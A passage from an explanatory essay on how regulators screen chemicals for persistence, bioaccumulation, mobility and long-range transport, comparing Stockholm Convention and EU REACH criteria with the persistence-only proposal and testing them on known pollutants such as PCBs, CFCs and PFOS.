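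According to Mackay and colleagues, this happens with every chemical, but those that dissolve more easily in water escape through the gills faster than they can build up. Russell, Gobas and Haffner (1999) found the same pattern in field data from a community of plankton, bottom-dwelling invertebrates and fish, where chlorinated chemicals with a log K_OW above 6.3 biomagnified and those below 5.5 did not.

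Mackay and colleagues also modelled a chain of five species, from phytoplankton to trout, and varied only how fast the animals broke the chemical down. The last column below shows the average increase per step, compounded over the chain's four steps.

| Half-life of the chemical through metabolism | Average change per step | Trout compared with phytoplankton |
|---|---|---|
| No breakdown | × 3.21 | about 106 times higher |
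| 69 days | × 1.42 | about 4 times higher |
| 35 days | × 0.95 | slightly lower |
| 14 days | × 0.49 | about 17 times lower |

Two chemicals with the same K_OW can therefore differ more than a thousandfold in the top predator, and K_OW gives no warning of it.

Biomagnification factors seem the better measure for this reason, and *A critical review and weight of evidence approach for assessing the bioaccumulation* of phenanthrene reports that scientific guidance favours them, while most regulators still set their criteria in terms of fish and water. But biomagnification is harder to measure consistently. Scientists often divide the concentration in an animal by its fat content before they compare species. If the true increase is 3 per step and each species has 1.2 times the fat content of its prey, that calculation gives 2.5. If fat content falls by the same factor, it gives 3.6. In extreme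 cases the same samples can show a chemical building up or thinning out, depending on the method. Mackay and colleagues recommend reporting both versions. (A European silicones industry body paid for open access to their paper, which uses silicones as an example.)

### Where fish and fat are the wrong guide

Fish lose chemicals that dissolve moderately well in water through their gills. Wolves and people breathe air, so they can breathe out only what evaporates from their tissues. The relevant measure for them is the octanol-air partition coefficient, K_OA. A chemical with a high K_OA stays in the fat, and they breathe out very little of it.

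Kelly and colleagues (2007), in *Food Web–Specific Biomagnification of Persistent Organic Pollutants*, showed that this leaves a large gap in the screen. Chemicals with a log K_OW between 2 and 5 did not biomagnify in aquatic food webs, but they could biomagnify strongly in air-breathing animals if their K_OA was high and the animals broke them down poorly. For example, the pesticide lindane did not accumulate in fish, but it did in Canadian wolves that had eaten lichen-fed caribou (*Out of Thin Air*, Scientific American).

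Kelly and colleagues estimated that a third of the organic chemicals in commercial use combine a low K_OW with a high K_OA. Probably far fewer build up in animals, because an animal that breaks a chemical down quickly will not accumulate it. Frank Gobas, who led the research, told Scientific American that most, if not all, of these chemicals would prove benign. He also said that metabolism data were missing for more than 90% of chemicals on the market, so nobody could tell which ones, if any, would be harmful.

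The EU's original bioaccumulation criterion in REACH covered only uptake from water by aquatic species. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, complained soon after a meeting of EU authorities in December 2008 that it therefore missed chemicals that build up in mammals through food. Since the 2011 revision, assessors can use other evidence as well, but they often have little because most research on bioaccumulation has been on aquatic animals, as *The Dessau workshop on bioaccumulation* points out.

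Octanol is also a poor substitute for an animal when the chemical does not collect in fat. Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are a large family of fluorinated chemicals, many of them extremely stable. Two of the best known, PFOS and PFOA, attach to proteins in the blood. In *Risk to human health related to the presence of perfluorooctane sulfonic acid* (2018), the European Food Safety Authority cites measurements showing that Baltic herring contained PFOS at about 13,000 times its concentration in the water, and PFOA at only about 220 times. The PFOA figure is far below any EU cutoff for bioaccumulation, yet people take up and retain both chemicals.

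### Chemicals that travel with water

The organic carbon-water coefficient, K_OC, measures a chemical's mobility. It is the chemical's concentration in the organic carbon of soil or sediment divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. A chemical with a low K_OC mostly stays in the water and moves with it rather than sticking to the soil or sediment.

Some chemicals gain or lose an electric charge as acidity changes, which affects how strongly they stick to soil. Umweltbundesamt's *The final PMT/vPvM criteria after public consultation*, a 2019 proposal for the EU's classes of persistent and mobile substances, therefore used the lowest K_OC between pH 4 and pH 9. That way, a chemical that is mobile only in acidic or only in alkaline soil still counts as mobile.

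Groundwater scientists use a simple formula to estimate how much sticking slows a chemical down:

R = 1 + (ρ/n) × f_OC × K_OC

R is the chemical's travel time through the ground divided by the water's. The symbol ρ is the mass of solids in kilograms per litre of ground, n is the fraction of the ground's volume that is water, and f_OC is the fraction of the solids that is organic carbon. Typical values for sand are 1.6 for ρ, 0.4 for n and 0.001 for f_OC.

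Suppose groundwater takes a year to flow from a leaking landfill to a town's well. A chemical with a log K_OC of 2 has an R of 1.4 and arrives after about 17 months, while one with a log K_OC of 5 has an R of 401 and takes about 400 years. If both have a half-life of five years, about 82% of the more mobile chemical reaches the well, and practically none of the other does.

Organic carbon in soil holds fat-soluble chemicals much as octanol does, so K_OC tends to rise with K_OW. A bioaccumulation screen based on K_OW will therefore often clear the chemicals most likely to reach a well.

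Once there, they can stay for a long time. Many chemicals degrade slowly in groundwater, which is cool, dark and often low in oxygen. Waterworks commonly filter water through activated carbon, but the carbon only removes chemicals that stick to it, so the most mobile ones soon pass through. In rivers, one town's treated wastewater becomes part of the next town's supply, along with any chemicals that treatment failed to remove.

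A person might excrete a chemical within a day and still always have some in their body if every glass of water they drink contains more. Their exposure could last a lifetime even if the chemical's bioconcentration factor (BCF) is close to 1.

### Reaching remote places

The simplest measure of how far a chemical can spread is its half-life in air. In a steady wind of 5 metres per second, air travels about 860 kilometres in two days, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. If a chemical has a half-life of two days, the Stockholm Convention's cutoff, half of it would remain after that trip.

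A long half-life in air does not mean that a chemical ever settles. A gas that stays in the air may travel around the world without reaching soil, water or wildlife in significant amounts.

Measurements in remote places avoid this problem. By the late 1960s, researchers in Finland and elsewhere had found caesium-137, which could only have come from nuclear tests, in lichen, reindeer and the Sami people of the Arctic. *Global monitoring of persistent organic pollutants (POPs) in biota, water and sediments* (Guardans, 2024) describes how these findings made long-distance transport through the air a central concern. New instruments, including a very sensitive detector that James Lovelock invented in 1957, then let chemists find PCBs and DDT in Arctic birds and fish. A European network set up after a 1979 treaty on air pollution now has more than 100 stations that follow the same protocols.

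Monitoring provides the most direct evidence that a chemical has travelled, but only after the chemical has arrived and somebody has looked for it. For this reason, governments can also use models to support a proposal under the Stockholm Convention.

The standard model is a screening tool from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that also publishes the fish test. It represents the world as one compartment each of air, water and soil. From a chemical's half-lives and its preference for air, water or octanol, it calculates three figures:

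- overall persistence, the chemical's lifetime across all three compartments
- characteristic travel distance, how far air or water carries it before most of it is gone
- transfer efficiency, how much of it passes from the air to the surface in a remote region

Assessors plot a chemical's travel distance against its persistence on one chart and its transfer efficiency against its persistence on another, then compare its position with those of known pollutants. The Stockholm Convention's review committee has used the tool for many candidates, including the plastic additive UV-328.

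### The emission fractions study

None of these figures measures how much of a chemical accumulates in a remote region, although it can hardly do harm there without accumulating. In *Added value of the emissions fractions approach when assessing a chemical's potential*, Breivik, McLachlan and Wania (2023) tested three alternatives, each a fraction of total emissions. f₁ measures how much of the chemical can spread to remote regions through air and water combined, f₂ measures how much reaches soil and water there, and f₃ measures how much accumulates in that soil and water.

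The team ran 12,615 chemicals that companies produce in large volumes through a modified version of the OECD tool. They ran each chemical three times, once with all emissions going to air, once to water and once to soil. They set the cutoff for each measure at the lowest value among 14 well-known pollutants, including several PCBs and DDT. The cutoff for f₃ came from PCB-28 and was 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, or about 8 kilograms for every 1,000 tonnes emitted. The cutoff for overall persistence was 480 days.

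| Result | Number of chemicals |
|---|---|
| Flagged on both existing charts | 1,131 |
| Flagged on at least one existing chart | 1,347 |
| Flagged by f₃ | 2,980 |
| Flagged by f₃ but on neither chart | 1,693 |
| Flagged on at least one chart but not by f₃ | 60 |

More than half of the chemicals that f₃ flagged, 1,580 of the 2,980, were below the cutoff for overall persistence. One was hexafluoropropanol, which has a half-life in air of about 310 days but an overall persistence of 174 days. It lasts long enough in the air to travel almost anywhere, and enough of it settles in remote places to exceed the f₃ cutoff.

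The simple half-life criteria did much worse than the charts. Only 304 of the 2,980 chemicals met the convention's cutoffs for both air and water. Breivik and colleagues conclude that the initial screening may discard many chemicals the convention is meant to control before the review committee considers their effects in remote regions. They see the screening criteria as an aid to finding chemicals that do harm far from their source, and think the decision should depend on how likely that harm is.

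The study is good evidence that the existing tool leaves out accumulation and combined transport through air and water, but weaker evidence of how many chemicals this affects. The team did not check the extra chemicals against measurements, so a chemical "missed" by the charts is one on which two calculations disagree. Of the 1,693 chemicals, 1,204 travel mainly on airborne particles, and the tool treats a chemical on a particle as not degrading at all. Breivik and colleagues acknowledge that this may flag some chemicals wrongly, and excluding the whole group would leave 489.

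The results also depend on the choice of reference pollutants. When the team added three others to the 14, the cutoff for travel distance fell from 1,021 to 228 kilometres, and the share of chemicals above it rose from 26% to 58%. A screen that flags most of the chemicals it tests does not help set priorities. The team also left out acids, bases and salts, which the tool cannot handle, so the figures do not cover chemicals like PFOA.

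The European chemical industry's research programme funded the work. It had no obvious reason to want a result that would bring more chemicals under suspicion, so bias in that direction is unlikely.

### How tonnage decides what anyone knows

All these measures are ratios or fractions, so they are the same for a gram of a chemical as for a million tonnes. The amount that ends up in the Arctic depends on f₃ multiplied by emissions, so volume also amplifies harm. The EU, however, uses volume mainly to decide how much information a company must supply.

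Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least 1 tonne of a substance a year has to register it. The requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. According to the Northern Irish safety regulator HSENI, a company in a higher band must also supply everything that the lower bands require.

| Tonnes a year | Annex added | Main additions relevant to persistence, accumulation and mobility |
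|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | VII | K_OW, solubility in water, vapour pressure, ready-biodegradability test |
| 10 or more | VIII | Screening test for sticking to soil and sediment; a chemical safety report |
| 100 or more | IX | Bioaccumulation in aquatic species, preferably fish; simulation tests in water, sediment and soil |
| 1,000 or more | X | Further degradation tests where needed; long-term toxicity to sediment organisms |

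Each band also adds toxicity tests. From 100 tonnes, a company can register before running all the new tests by submitting a proposal and a timetable for them under *Annex IX Standard Information Requirements for Substances Manufactured or Imported* (2018). In the lowest band, 1 to 10 tonnes, substances already on the market when REACH began needed only physical and chemical data if they met neither of two warning criteria, according to the Irish regulator HSA.

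Tonnage is not part of the definition of a PBT or vPvB substance, so a chemical made at 5 tonnes a year can qualify. But below 100 tonnes a year, assessors often have a K_OW and a flask test instead of a measured BCF and half-life, so they are less likely to identify a substance that qualifies.

A chemical with a low annual volume can still build up in the environment if it breaks down slowly. If 5 tonnes of a chemical with a half-life of 20 years escape every year, the stock eventually levels off at about 144 tonnes. Annual releases of 1,000 tonnes of a chemical with a half-life of 10 days produce a stock of only about 40 tonnes. Yet the first chemical falls in the lowest band for testing and the second in the top band.

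The bands can also understate how much of a chemical is in use, because each registrant reports only its own volume, as reachonline.eu's *Annex VI* sets out. If twelve companies each import 90 tonnes of the same substance a year, the total is 1,080 tonnes, which would be enough for the top band if one company imported it all. But each company is below 100 tonnes, so none would normally have to propose a bioaccumulation test in fish. Companies that register the same substance generally have to do so jointly and share data, but the requirements depend on the largest single tonnage among them, not the sum. If 300 companies each import 0.9 tonnes a year, they bring in 270 tonnes without any registration.

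## Choosing the rule: which properties are enough to act on

Assessors can measure how long a chemical lasts, how strongly it accumulates, how easily it moves and how toxic it is. Lawmakers must then decide which of these properties justify action, and at what levels. The table gives the cutoffs for five rules in force and one proposal. Where a cell lists several half-lives, a chemical meets the cutoff if it exceeds any one of them.

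| Rule | Persistence (half-life) | Accumulation or mobility | Spread | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | Over 2 months in water, or 6 months in soil or sediment | BCF or BAF over 5,000; without such data, log K_OW over 5 | Measurements far from the source, or monitoring or models that indicate long-range transport; half-life in air over 2 days if it travels that way | Adverse effects, or toxicity data indicating potential damage |
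| PBT (EU) | Over 60 days in marine water, 40 in fresh water, 180 in marine sediment, 120 in freshwater sediment or 120 in soil | BCF over 2,000 | None | Long-term no-effect level below 0.01 mg/l, or an EU classification for certain chronic harms |
| vPvB (EU) | Over 60 days in any water, 180 in any sediment or 180 in soil | BCF over 5,000 | None | None |
| PMT (EU) | As for PBT | log K_OC below 3 | None | As for PBT |
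| vPvM (EU) | As for vPvB | log K_OC below 2 | None | None |
| P-sufficient (proposal) | Not fixed; over 6 months as a guide, or the vPvB figures | None | None | None |

Under the Stockholm Convention, governments can make a case against a chemical without relying on the convention's figures, either by claiming that it is "otherwise sufficiently persistent" or by citing levels in wildlife instead of a BCF. The EU's figures are firmer, though assessors use expert judgement where they cannot apply them directly. REACH sets the PBT and vPvB figures in *Annex XIII Criteria for the Identification of Persistent, Bioaccumulative and Toxic Substances*, and the European Commission repeated them in its 2023 regulation.

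The vPvB cutoffs are almost the same as the convention's figures for persistence and accumulation, since two months is about 61 days and six months about 183. In effect, the EU acts on those two properties at about the convention's levels, but without requiring evidence of spread or harm.

The toxicity criterion requires stronger evidence for some harms than for others. A suspected danger to reproduction is enough for a chemical to count as toxic, but a cancer risk counts only if the chemical is a known or presumed carcinogen.

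The EU has no class for suspected PBT or vPvB substances, although the 2023 regulation has one for suspected endocrine disruptors. The Commission decided that a class based on screening data, such as flask tests and K_OW, would include too many chemicals. The choice of cutoff also affects how many chemicals are included. The German environment agency (UBA, 2023) found that 2.6% of 13,405 registered chemical structures met its proposed criteria for mobile chemicals, compared with 1.9% under the Commission's.

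### One chemical, six verdicts

Suppose a company makes a stain repellent with a half-life of five years in soil, a BCF of 3,000 and a log K_OC of 2.5. (Chemicals that dissolve in fat are rarely this mobile, but one that binds to proteins can be.) Its long-term no-effect level in fish is 0.5 milligrams per litre, fifty times the EU's cutoff for toxicity. Researchers have found it in Arctic seawater. In year ten, a new study leads the authorities to classify it as suspected of harming reproduction.

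| Rule | Verdict in year one | Verdict after the study |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | Probably not: BCF too low, little sign of harm | Possible, since high toxicity can make up for a low BCF |
| PBT | No | Yes |
| vPvB | No: BCF too low | No |
| PMT | No | Yes |
| vPvM | No: log K_OC too high | No |
| P-sufficient | Yes | Yes |

The chemical is the same in both columns. But if the company released it steadily, 54% of the amount released in those ten years is still in the soil when the verdicts change.

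Small differences in the measurements would have mattered as much as the study did. The chemical would have been vPvB from the start with a BCF of 5,100, and vPvM with a log K_OC of 1.9. One laboratory result can therefore determine whether the authorities act at once or wait for evidence of harm. Under the P-sufficient approach, they would act without that evidence if the half-life was long enough.

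### The case for acting on persistence alone

Cousins and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat high persistence as a stand-in for effects and act on it without waiting for proof of any particular effect. They give three reasons: testing will miss some effects of persistent chemicals, rising concentrations may pass the threshold for one effect after another, and a ban cannot remove what is already in the environment.

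The middle step can be written as a probability, F(C), that a chemical causes serious harm of some kind, known or unknown, at concentration C or below. F cannot fall as C rises, because a higher concentration passes every threshold for harm that a lower one does. If a short-lived chemical is released at a constant rate, its concentration soon levels off, and so does F. For a persistent chemical, C can keep rising for decades, and F may rise with it.

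The argument does not establish how fast F rises. For a harmless chemical, F stays close to zero at every concentration the environment will reach, so its persistence does no damage. The case for the P-sufficient approach depends on how common such chemicals are, and most objections to it are about this.

Cousins and colleagues add that a persistent chemical might be harmless by itself but contribute to harm from a mixture. A chemical at a safe level today will still be in the environment when companies release others, and the combination may be harmful even if each one is below its own threshold. No test on the first chemical could reveal this, because the others may not exist yet.

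They also reject the view that persistence shows only that a chemical is present. Assessors can already use the half-life to forecast how much of today's stock will remain in ten years, but they cannot make a comparable forecast about effects they have not discovered.

The proposal covers only organic (carbon-based) chemicals. Cousins and colleagues expect it to affect a small share of those on the market and would leave the rest to existing methods. They proposed it because REACH did not require companies to estimate or reduce emissions of a chemical that was very persistent but neither PBT nor vPvB. Some of these chemicals are now labelled vPvM. But a very persistent chemical with a BCF of 5,000 or less and a log K_OC of 2 or more is still neither vPvB nor vPvM, the two EU classes that require no evidence of toxicity.

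### What bioaccumulation adds

Cousins and colleagues argue that bioaccumulation is not a useful criterion for preventing irreversible contamination. A highly persistent chemical usually stays in the environment much longer than in any one body, so the level in an animal that is still exposed can fall only as fast as the level in its surroundings.

A simple calculation shows when this holds. Suppose the level in a long-lived animal has settled, and then all emissions stop. The chemical disappears from the environment at rate λ and from the animal at rate k, where each rate is ln 2 divided by the half-life. The level in the animal after time t, as a share of its starting level, is

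(k·e^(−λt) − λ·e^(−kt)) / (k − λ)

| Half-life in the environment | Half-life in the animal | Time for the level in the animal to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 5 days | 50 years |
| 50 years | 5 years | 58 years |
| 60 days | 5 days | 68 days |
| 60 days | 5 years | 5.2 years |

When the chemical lasts 50 years in the environment, how fast the animal gets rid of it hardly affects the recovery time. A half-life in the body that is 365 times longer adds only eight years.

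The result is different when the half-life in the environment is 60 days, the EU's cutoff for very persistent chemicals in water. Slow excretion then lengthens recovery from about two months to about five years. Cousins and colleagues are therefore right about the most persistent chemicals, but not about every chemical that exceeds the cutoff they suggest borrowing from REACH. Near that cutoff, bioaccumulation still helps to show how reversible the contamination is.

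Bioaccumulation also affects how bad the contamination gets. Cousins and colleagues accept that high bioaccumulation is an additional concern, but they argue that low bioaccumulation does not make a highly persistent chemical safe. The EU's classes for mobile chemicals reflect a similar view.

### Threats nobody has discovered

A related argument comes from research on planetary boundaries. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed these in 2009 as limits on human pressures, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, beyond which the Earth's climate and ecosystems may become unstable. Chemical pollution was one of the original boundaries, but nobody had worked out where its limit lay.

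Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, argued that there is no single limit for chemicals but many, some of them still undiscovered. They looked for conditions under which a chemical could cross one of these before anybody knew it existed. MacLeod, Breitholtz and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are Planetary Boundary threats*, state three, which a chemical has to meet together:

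1. It has an unknown disruptive effect on a vital Earth system process.
2. Nobody discovers the effect until it is a problem at the global scale.
3. The effect is not readily reversible.

If any one of these conditions fails, people can contain the problem. If they already know about the effect, they can manage it. If they discover the effect while the chemical is still confined to one region, they can stop the chemical from spreading. If the effect is reversible, they can ban the chemical and wait for the effect to reverse.

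MacLeod and colleagues turned the conditions into profiles that describe a chemical's effects and how the environment is exposed to it. The earlier measurements match some of the conditions better than others.

| Condition | What assessors can measure instead |
|---|---|
| Unknown disruptive effect | Nothing about the chemical itself; scientists can only watch Earth system processes for unexplained changes |
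| Found only once it is global | Half-life in air, distance travelled, the share of emissions that reaches remote regions |
| Not readily reversible | Half-life in each medium, overall persistence, the size of the stock |

MacLeod and colleagues call the first condition the most difficult to screen for. They recommend ranking chemicals by exposure, while other scientists monitor processes such as nutrient cycling for unexpected disruption. The ranking is a hazard-agnostic screen because it selects chemicals by how far they spread and how long they persist.

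It is also narrower than the P-sufficient approach, because persistent chemicals don't always spread. A chemical that sticks to soil near a factory may last for a century and never reach another country. Regulators using the P-sufficient approach would still flag it, although the damage would be local. If global threats were the only concern, they would justify a rule that requires both persistence and long-range transport, which are the Stockholm Convention's criteria without those for accumulation and harm.

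Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026), in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, still think persistence stands out from the other properties. They find that PFAS and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damaged the ozone layer, both meet the three conditions. Their version of the first condition is broader than MacLeod's because it also covers effects on human health and wildlife. A chemical can therefore satisfy it by causing cancer around the world, without disturbing the climate or any other planetary process.

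### The 2022 verdict on chemicals as a whole

Persson, Carney Almroth and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* that humanity had already crossed the boundary for "novel entities", because production and releases were growing faster than anyone could assess or monitor them. The term covers synthetic chemicals and plastics, as well as natural materials such as metals that people release in new ways or in much larger amounts.

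"Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities" sought a measure of how close the world was to the limit for chemical pollution, similar to carbon dioxide for the climate. It had to be feasible to collect, clearly linked to effects, and broad enough to cover the whole problem. Production figures are broad and fairly easy to collect but reveal little about effects, while measurements of toxic effects are more relevant but cover few chemicals. The paper found no single measure that met all three requirements, so it combined several. Chemical production had grown 50-fold since 1950, about 350,000 chemicals and mixtures were on the world market, and companies had registered nearly 70,000 of them in the previous decade. Only a fraction had been assessed for risk or safety.

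In *Comment on "Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities"*, Kunnas (2022) objected that the original paper never located the boundary. In his view, it had shown that societies test chemicals too slowly, which makes the boundary societal rather than planetary. The criticism is fair, because for production volumes the paper says only that nobody has proved current growth to be safe, which does not show that it is unsafe. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Novel entities* nevertheless lists the boundary as crossed.

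Kunnas did not think the situation was safe either, and called for a moratorium on new chemicals until assessors had cleared the backlog. He accepted the finding that testing cannot keep up. That finding also matters for the choice of rule, because each chemical takes longer if assessors have to establish persistence, accumulation and toxicity before anyone acts than if persistence alone is enough.

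He also doubted that ordinary screening for toxicity and persistence would rule out surprises. He points out that until 1974 people considered CFCs mostly harmless because they were not toxic, flammable or corrosive. No standard test would have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, but a regulator acting on persistence alone would not have needed to foresee it, because CFCs last for decades or longer in the atmosphere. Scheringer and colleagues cite a warning from 1972, two years before anyone proposed that CFCs destroy ozone. A researcher named Goldman wrote that the stability of the carbon–fluorine bond, together with growing use of such compounds, posed "at least a potential threat to the environment".

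One warning that came true is weak evidence for a rule. The CFC example also shows a weakness in borrowing the EU's persistence cutoffs, which cover water, sediment and soil but not air. A chemical that persists only in the atmosphere could cause the same kind of harm as CFCs without ever qualifying as very persistent.

### Is persistence a harm?

The simplest objection is that persistence does not injure anyone, and Cousins and colleagues agree. They disagree with other scientists about how much a chemical's effects depend on persistence itself and how much on exposure in general.

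Mackay, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The Role Of Persistence In Chemical Evaluations*, treat persistence as one of several influences on exposure. If companies keep releasing a chemical, and people or animals come into contact with it before it degrades, exposure never stops, however short the half-life. Some scientists call such chemicals pseudo-persistent, but Mackay and colleagues prefer "continuously present". They treat persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity as a first screen. If the screen raises concern, assessors would model where the chemical goes and then, if necessary, carry out a full risk assessment with local figures for quantities and effects.

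Cousins and colleagues reply that this exposure ends soon after the emissions do. In a model of a single well-mixed box, a chemical with a half-life of 2 days, released at 1,000 times the rate of one with a half-life of 2,000 days, builds up to the same stock while both are in use. After a ban, the short-lived chemical causes one-thousandth as much further exposure as the long-lived one.

Mackay and colleagues are therefore right about the years when a chemical is in use, because a rule based on persistence would overlook a non-persistent chemical that does just as much damage as a persistent one. Scheringer and colleagues accept that highly toxic chemicals that don't persist are also a problem, but say they need a different kind of management. The P-sufficient approach guards against discovering the harm from a persistent chemical too late, and regulators would still need ordinary risk assessment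 for other chemicals.

Using persistence as the only criterion also has a practical drawback, because errors in assessing it matter more. Webster, Mackay and Wania (1998), in *Evaluating environmental persistence*, found severe problems in estimating half-lives and gave examples of chemicals that pass/fail cutoffs could misclassify. Suppose persistence tests and accumulation tests are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. A rule that requires both properties would wrongly flag 1% of the chemicals that have neither, compared with 10% for a rule based on persistence alone. But it would miss 19% of the chemicals that have both, compared with 10% for the persistence rule.

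A higher cutoff would reduce the false alarms. Schäffer and colleagues found that the tests are reliable for chemicals that degrade very slowly, and that most of the doubtful cases degrade at intermediate rates. This is a reason to set the cutoff for a persistence-only rule well above 60 days in water, the lowest of the EU's figures for very persistent chemicals. Cousins and colleagues do not specify a number.

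### Inert materials

Sand, glass and nitrogen persist indefinitely, but nobody wants to ban them. Cousins and colleagues limit their proposal to organic chemicals, so it excludes water, nitrogen, salts, minerals, concrete and metals. The EU's four classes have a similar limit, though they include organic compounds that contain metals.

This exclusion makes sense for two reasons. A half-life means little for an element, because elements cannot degrade. And human releases of sand or nitrogen add very little to what living things have always been exposed to, so past experience is a good guide to their safety, while nobody has comparable experience with a newly invented molecule. The exclusion cannot be meant to separate harmless substances from harmful ones, because it also leaves out mercury and lead.

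Synthetic materials that seem inert are harder to judge. Regulators have traditionally treated most plastics as a low concern because the molecules are too large for living things to absorb. But animals get tangled in plastic debris or swallow it, and the debris slowly breaks into smaller pieces. A material can be inert in every toxicity test and still do physical damage once enough builds up. Cousins and colleagues think their approach could suit plastics, though they did not design it for them. CFCs also seemed inert under the conditions people had tested.

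These cases show that when people call a chemical "inert", they usually mean it has none of the effects somebody has checked for. They do not prove that every persistent synthetic chemical will turn out to be harmful. Supporters of the P-sufficient approach accept this but would still flag a chemical such as trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), whose known toxicity they described in 2019 as relatively low.

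### Stability as the selling point

People often buy a chemical because it persists. A coolant has to survive years inside a machine, and a coating has to withstand heat and cleaning. Cousins and colleagues quote an internal document from the 1980s in which the manufacturer 3M called stability one of the most desirable properties of fluorinated chemicals. 3M also acknowledged that stability means persistence in the environment, and that this can be a cause for concern, especially when the chemical also accumulates or affects living things.

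A manufacturer can often remove a toxic impurity without making the product worse, but a less stable coating may not work as well. A rule against persistence therefore sacrifices more product performance than a similar rule against an unwanted side effect.

The reply is to treat each use of a chemical separately. Cousins and colleagues would start by phasing out uses that have alternatives or serve only convenience. Where health or safety depends on a chemical and no alternative is feasible, they would keep it and limit its release. Scheringer and colleagues add that a different process can sometimes make the chemical unnecessary. For example, chrome platers used PFOS to suppress mist above their baths, but they can avoid it by keeping the baths under reduced pressure.

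Scheringer and colleagues also argue for acting early. As more products come to depend on a chemical, it costs more to replace and companies resist replacing it more strongly. By the time the harm is clear, a ban has become expensive as well as slow to take effect.

A persistence-only rule would also prevent one way of evading regulation. If regulators restrict a chemical because it is toxic or accumulates, a manufacturer can switch to a relative that is just as stable but has a lower BCF or no toxicity data. Under the P-sufficient approach, regulators would flag the replacement for the same reason as the original. That makes the rule more effective and more expensive, because the manufacturer cannot keep the stability by changing another property.

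### How much precaution

The usual statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures. High persistence makes damage hard to reverse, but it does not show a threat of damage. The principle therefore supports a rule based on persistence alone only if an undiscovered effect counts as a threat. The cost of the restriction also matters, because the principle refers to cost-effective measures.

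In *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026) criticise a stricter use of the same idea. In 2023, Richardson and colleagues set the boundary for novel entities at zero, so that none would be allowed into the environment unless fully characterised. Jahnke and colleagues, six of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, accept the logic but reject the limit of zero. They argue that societies depend on synthetic materials and that such a limit does not help anyone decide which chemicals to tackle first. They distinguish pure precaution, which aims at safety from everything unknown, from operational precaution, which tolerates some uncertainty.

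Their criticism applies less strongly to the P-sufficient approach, which covers only a minority of chemicals and lets essential uses continue. They themselves suggest tracking the share of production that consists of highly persistent or mobile materials. But a persistence-only rule is closer to pure precaution than any rule in force, because even a reassuring toxicity result would not clear a chemical.

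Whether that is reasonable depends on two costs. Let K be the cost of restricting a chemical, H the cost of finding out too late that it is harmful, and p the chance that it is. On average, an early restriction pays off if

p × H > K

If H is 100 times K, a 1% chance of harm is enough to justify acting. Persistence lowers this threshold by raising H. In the single-box model, exposure after a late ban grows with the square of the half-life. If the damage is proportional to that exposure, doubling the half-life quadruples H, so a quarter of the probability is enough. Even a remote risk may justify banning a use that people could easily give up, because K is small, but K may be so large for a medical device with no alternative that only strong evidence would justify a ban.

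This calculation supports precaution without assuming that most persistent chemicals are harmful. Cousins and colleagues go further, arguing that so many known persistent chemicals have caused serious damage that regulating the rest would be "an act of prevention, not just of precaution". They think it very likely that more will prove harmful.

Their evidence is too weak to support that claim. Their main examples are CFCs, PCBs and PFAS, which are well known because they did damage. Suppose companies had sold 1,000 persistent chemicals, 50 of them seriously harmful, and scientists had closely studied those 50 and 10 of the others. Then 83% of the closely studied chemicals would be seriously harmful, compared with 5% of all those sold.

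An estimate can also be too low, because harm takes a long time to find. According to Scheringer and colleagues, PFOA was officially recognised as a human carcinogen only in 2024, 75 years after it came on the market. Some of the 940 unstudied chemicals in the example may also be harmful, which would make 5% too low. We cannot tell from a list of disasters which error is larger, because the list leaves out the persistent chemicals that have been in use just as long without causing known harm.

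## Testing the rules on chemicals whose harm is now known

One way to compare the rules is to apply them to chemicals that have already caused harm and see which ones each rule would have flagged. Of the six cases below, PCBs, the ozone-depleting CFCs and the fluorinated chemical PFOS are familiar. D4 is a silicone compound that escapes from silicone products and cosmetics. Oil companies added tetraethyl lead to petrol from the 1920s to stop engines knocking. Diclofenac is a painkiller that farmers in South Asia gave to sick cattle, and it poisoned the vultures that ate the carcasses.

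| Chemical | Half-life | Build-up in living things | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs (PCB 180) | About 6 years in water, 19 in sediment, 114 in soil | Strong, and rising up the food chain | Failed reproduction in seals and eagles, effects on unborn children |
| CFCs | Many decades to a century or more in the stratosphere | Negligible | Ozone loss, global warming |
| PFOS | Too long to observe | BCF below 5,000, but builds up in air-breathing predators | Effects on development and the immune system |
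| D4 | 242–365 days in sediment, about 4 days in water | BCF of 12,400 in fish, no build-up in mammals | Harms fish and water fleas above 5 micrograms per litre |
| Tetraethyl lead | Hours to days in sunlit air, but the lead itself never degrades | Lead collects in bone | Damage to children's brains |
| Diclofenac | Days or less in cattle and in sunlit water | Low | Kidney failure in vultures |

The figures for D4 and PCB 180, one of about 200 PCBs, come from *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals* (McLachlan, 2018). The next table applies each rule's cutoffs to these properties.

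| Chemical | Stockholm Convention | PBT | vPvB | Persistence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs | No | No | No | Yes, if half-life in air counts |
| PFOS | Not on BCF; listed on other evidence | Probably, on other evidence | Probably, on other evidence | Yes |
| D4 | Yes, at the first screening | Yes | Yes | Yes, in sediment |
| Tetraethyl lead | No | No | No | No |
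| Diclofenac | No | No | No | No |

Every rule flags PCBs, and none flags tetraethyl lead or diclofenac. Only a persistence rule flags CFCs. All four rules flag D4, although for the Stockholm Convention that is probably a mistake.

The table leaves out the EU's two classes for persistent and mobile chemicals. PCB 180 and D4 bind to organic carbon too strongly to qualify, with log K_OC values of 6.7 and 4.2, above the cutoff of 3. PFOS might qualify because, according to Cousins and colleagues, acids of its type bind to organic matter about as weakly as an uncharged chemical with a log K_OW of 2.

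### PCBs and CFCs

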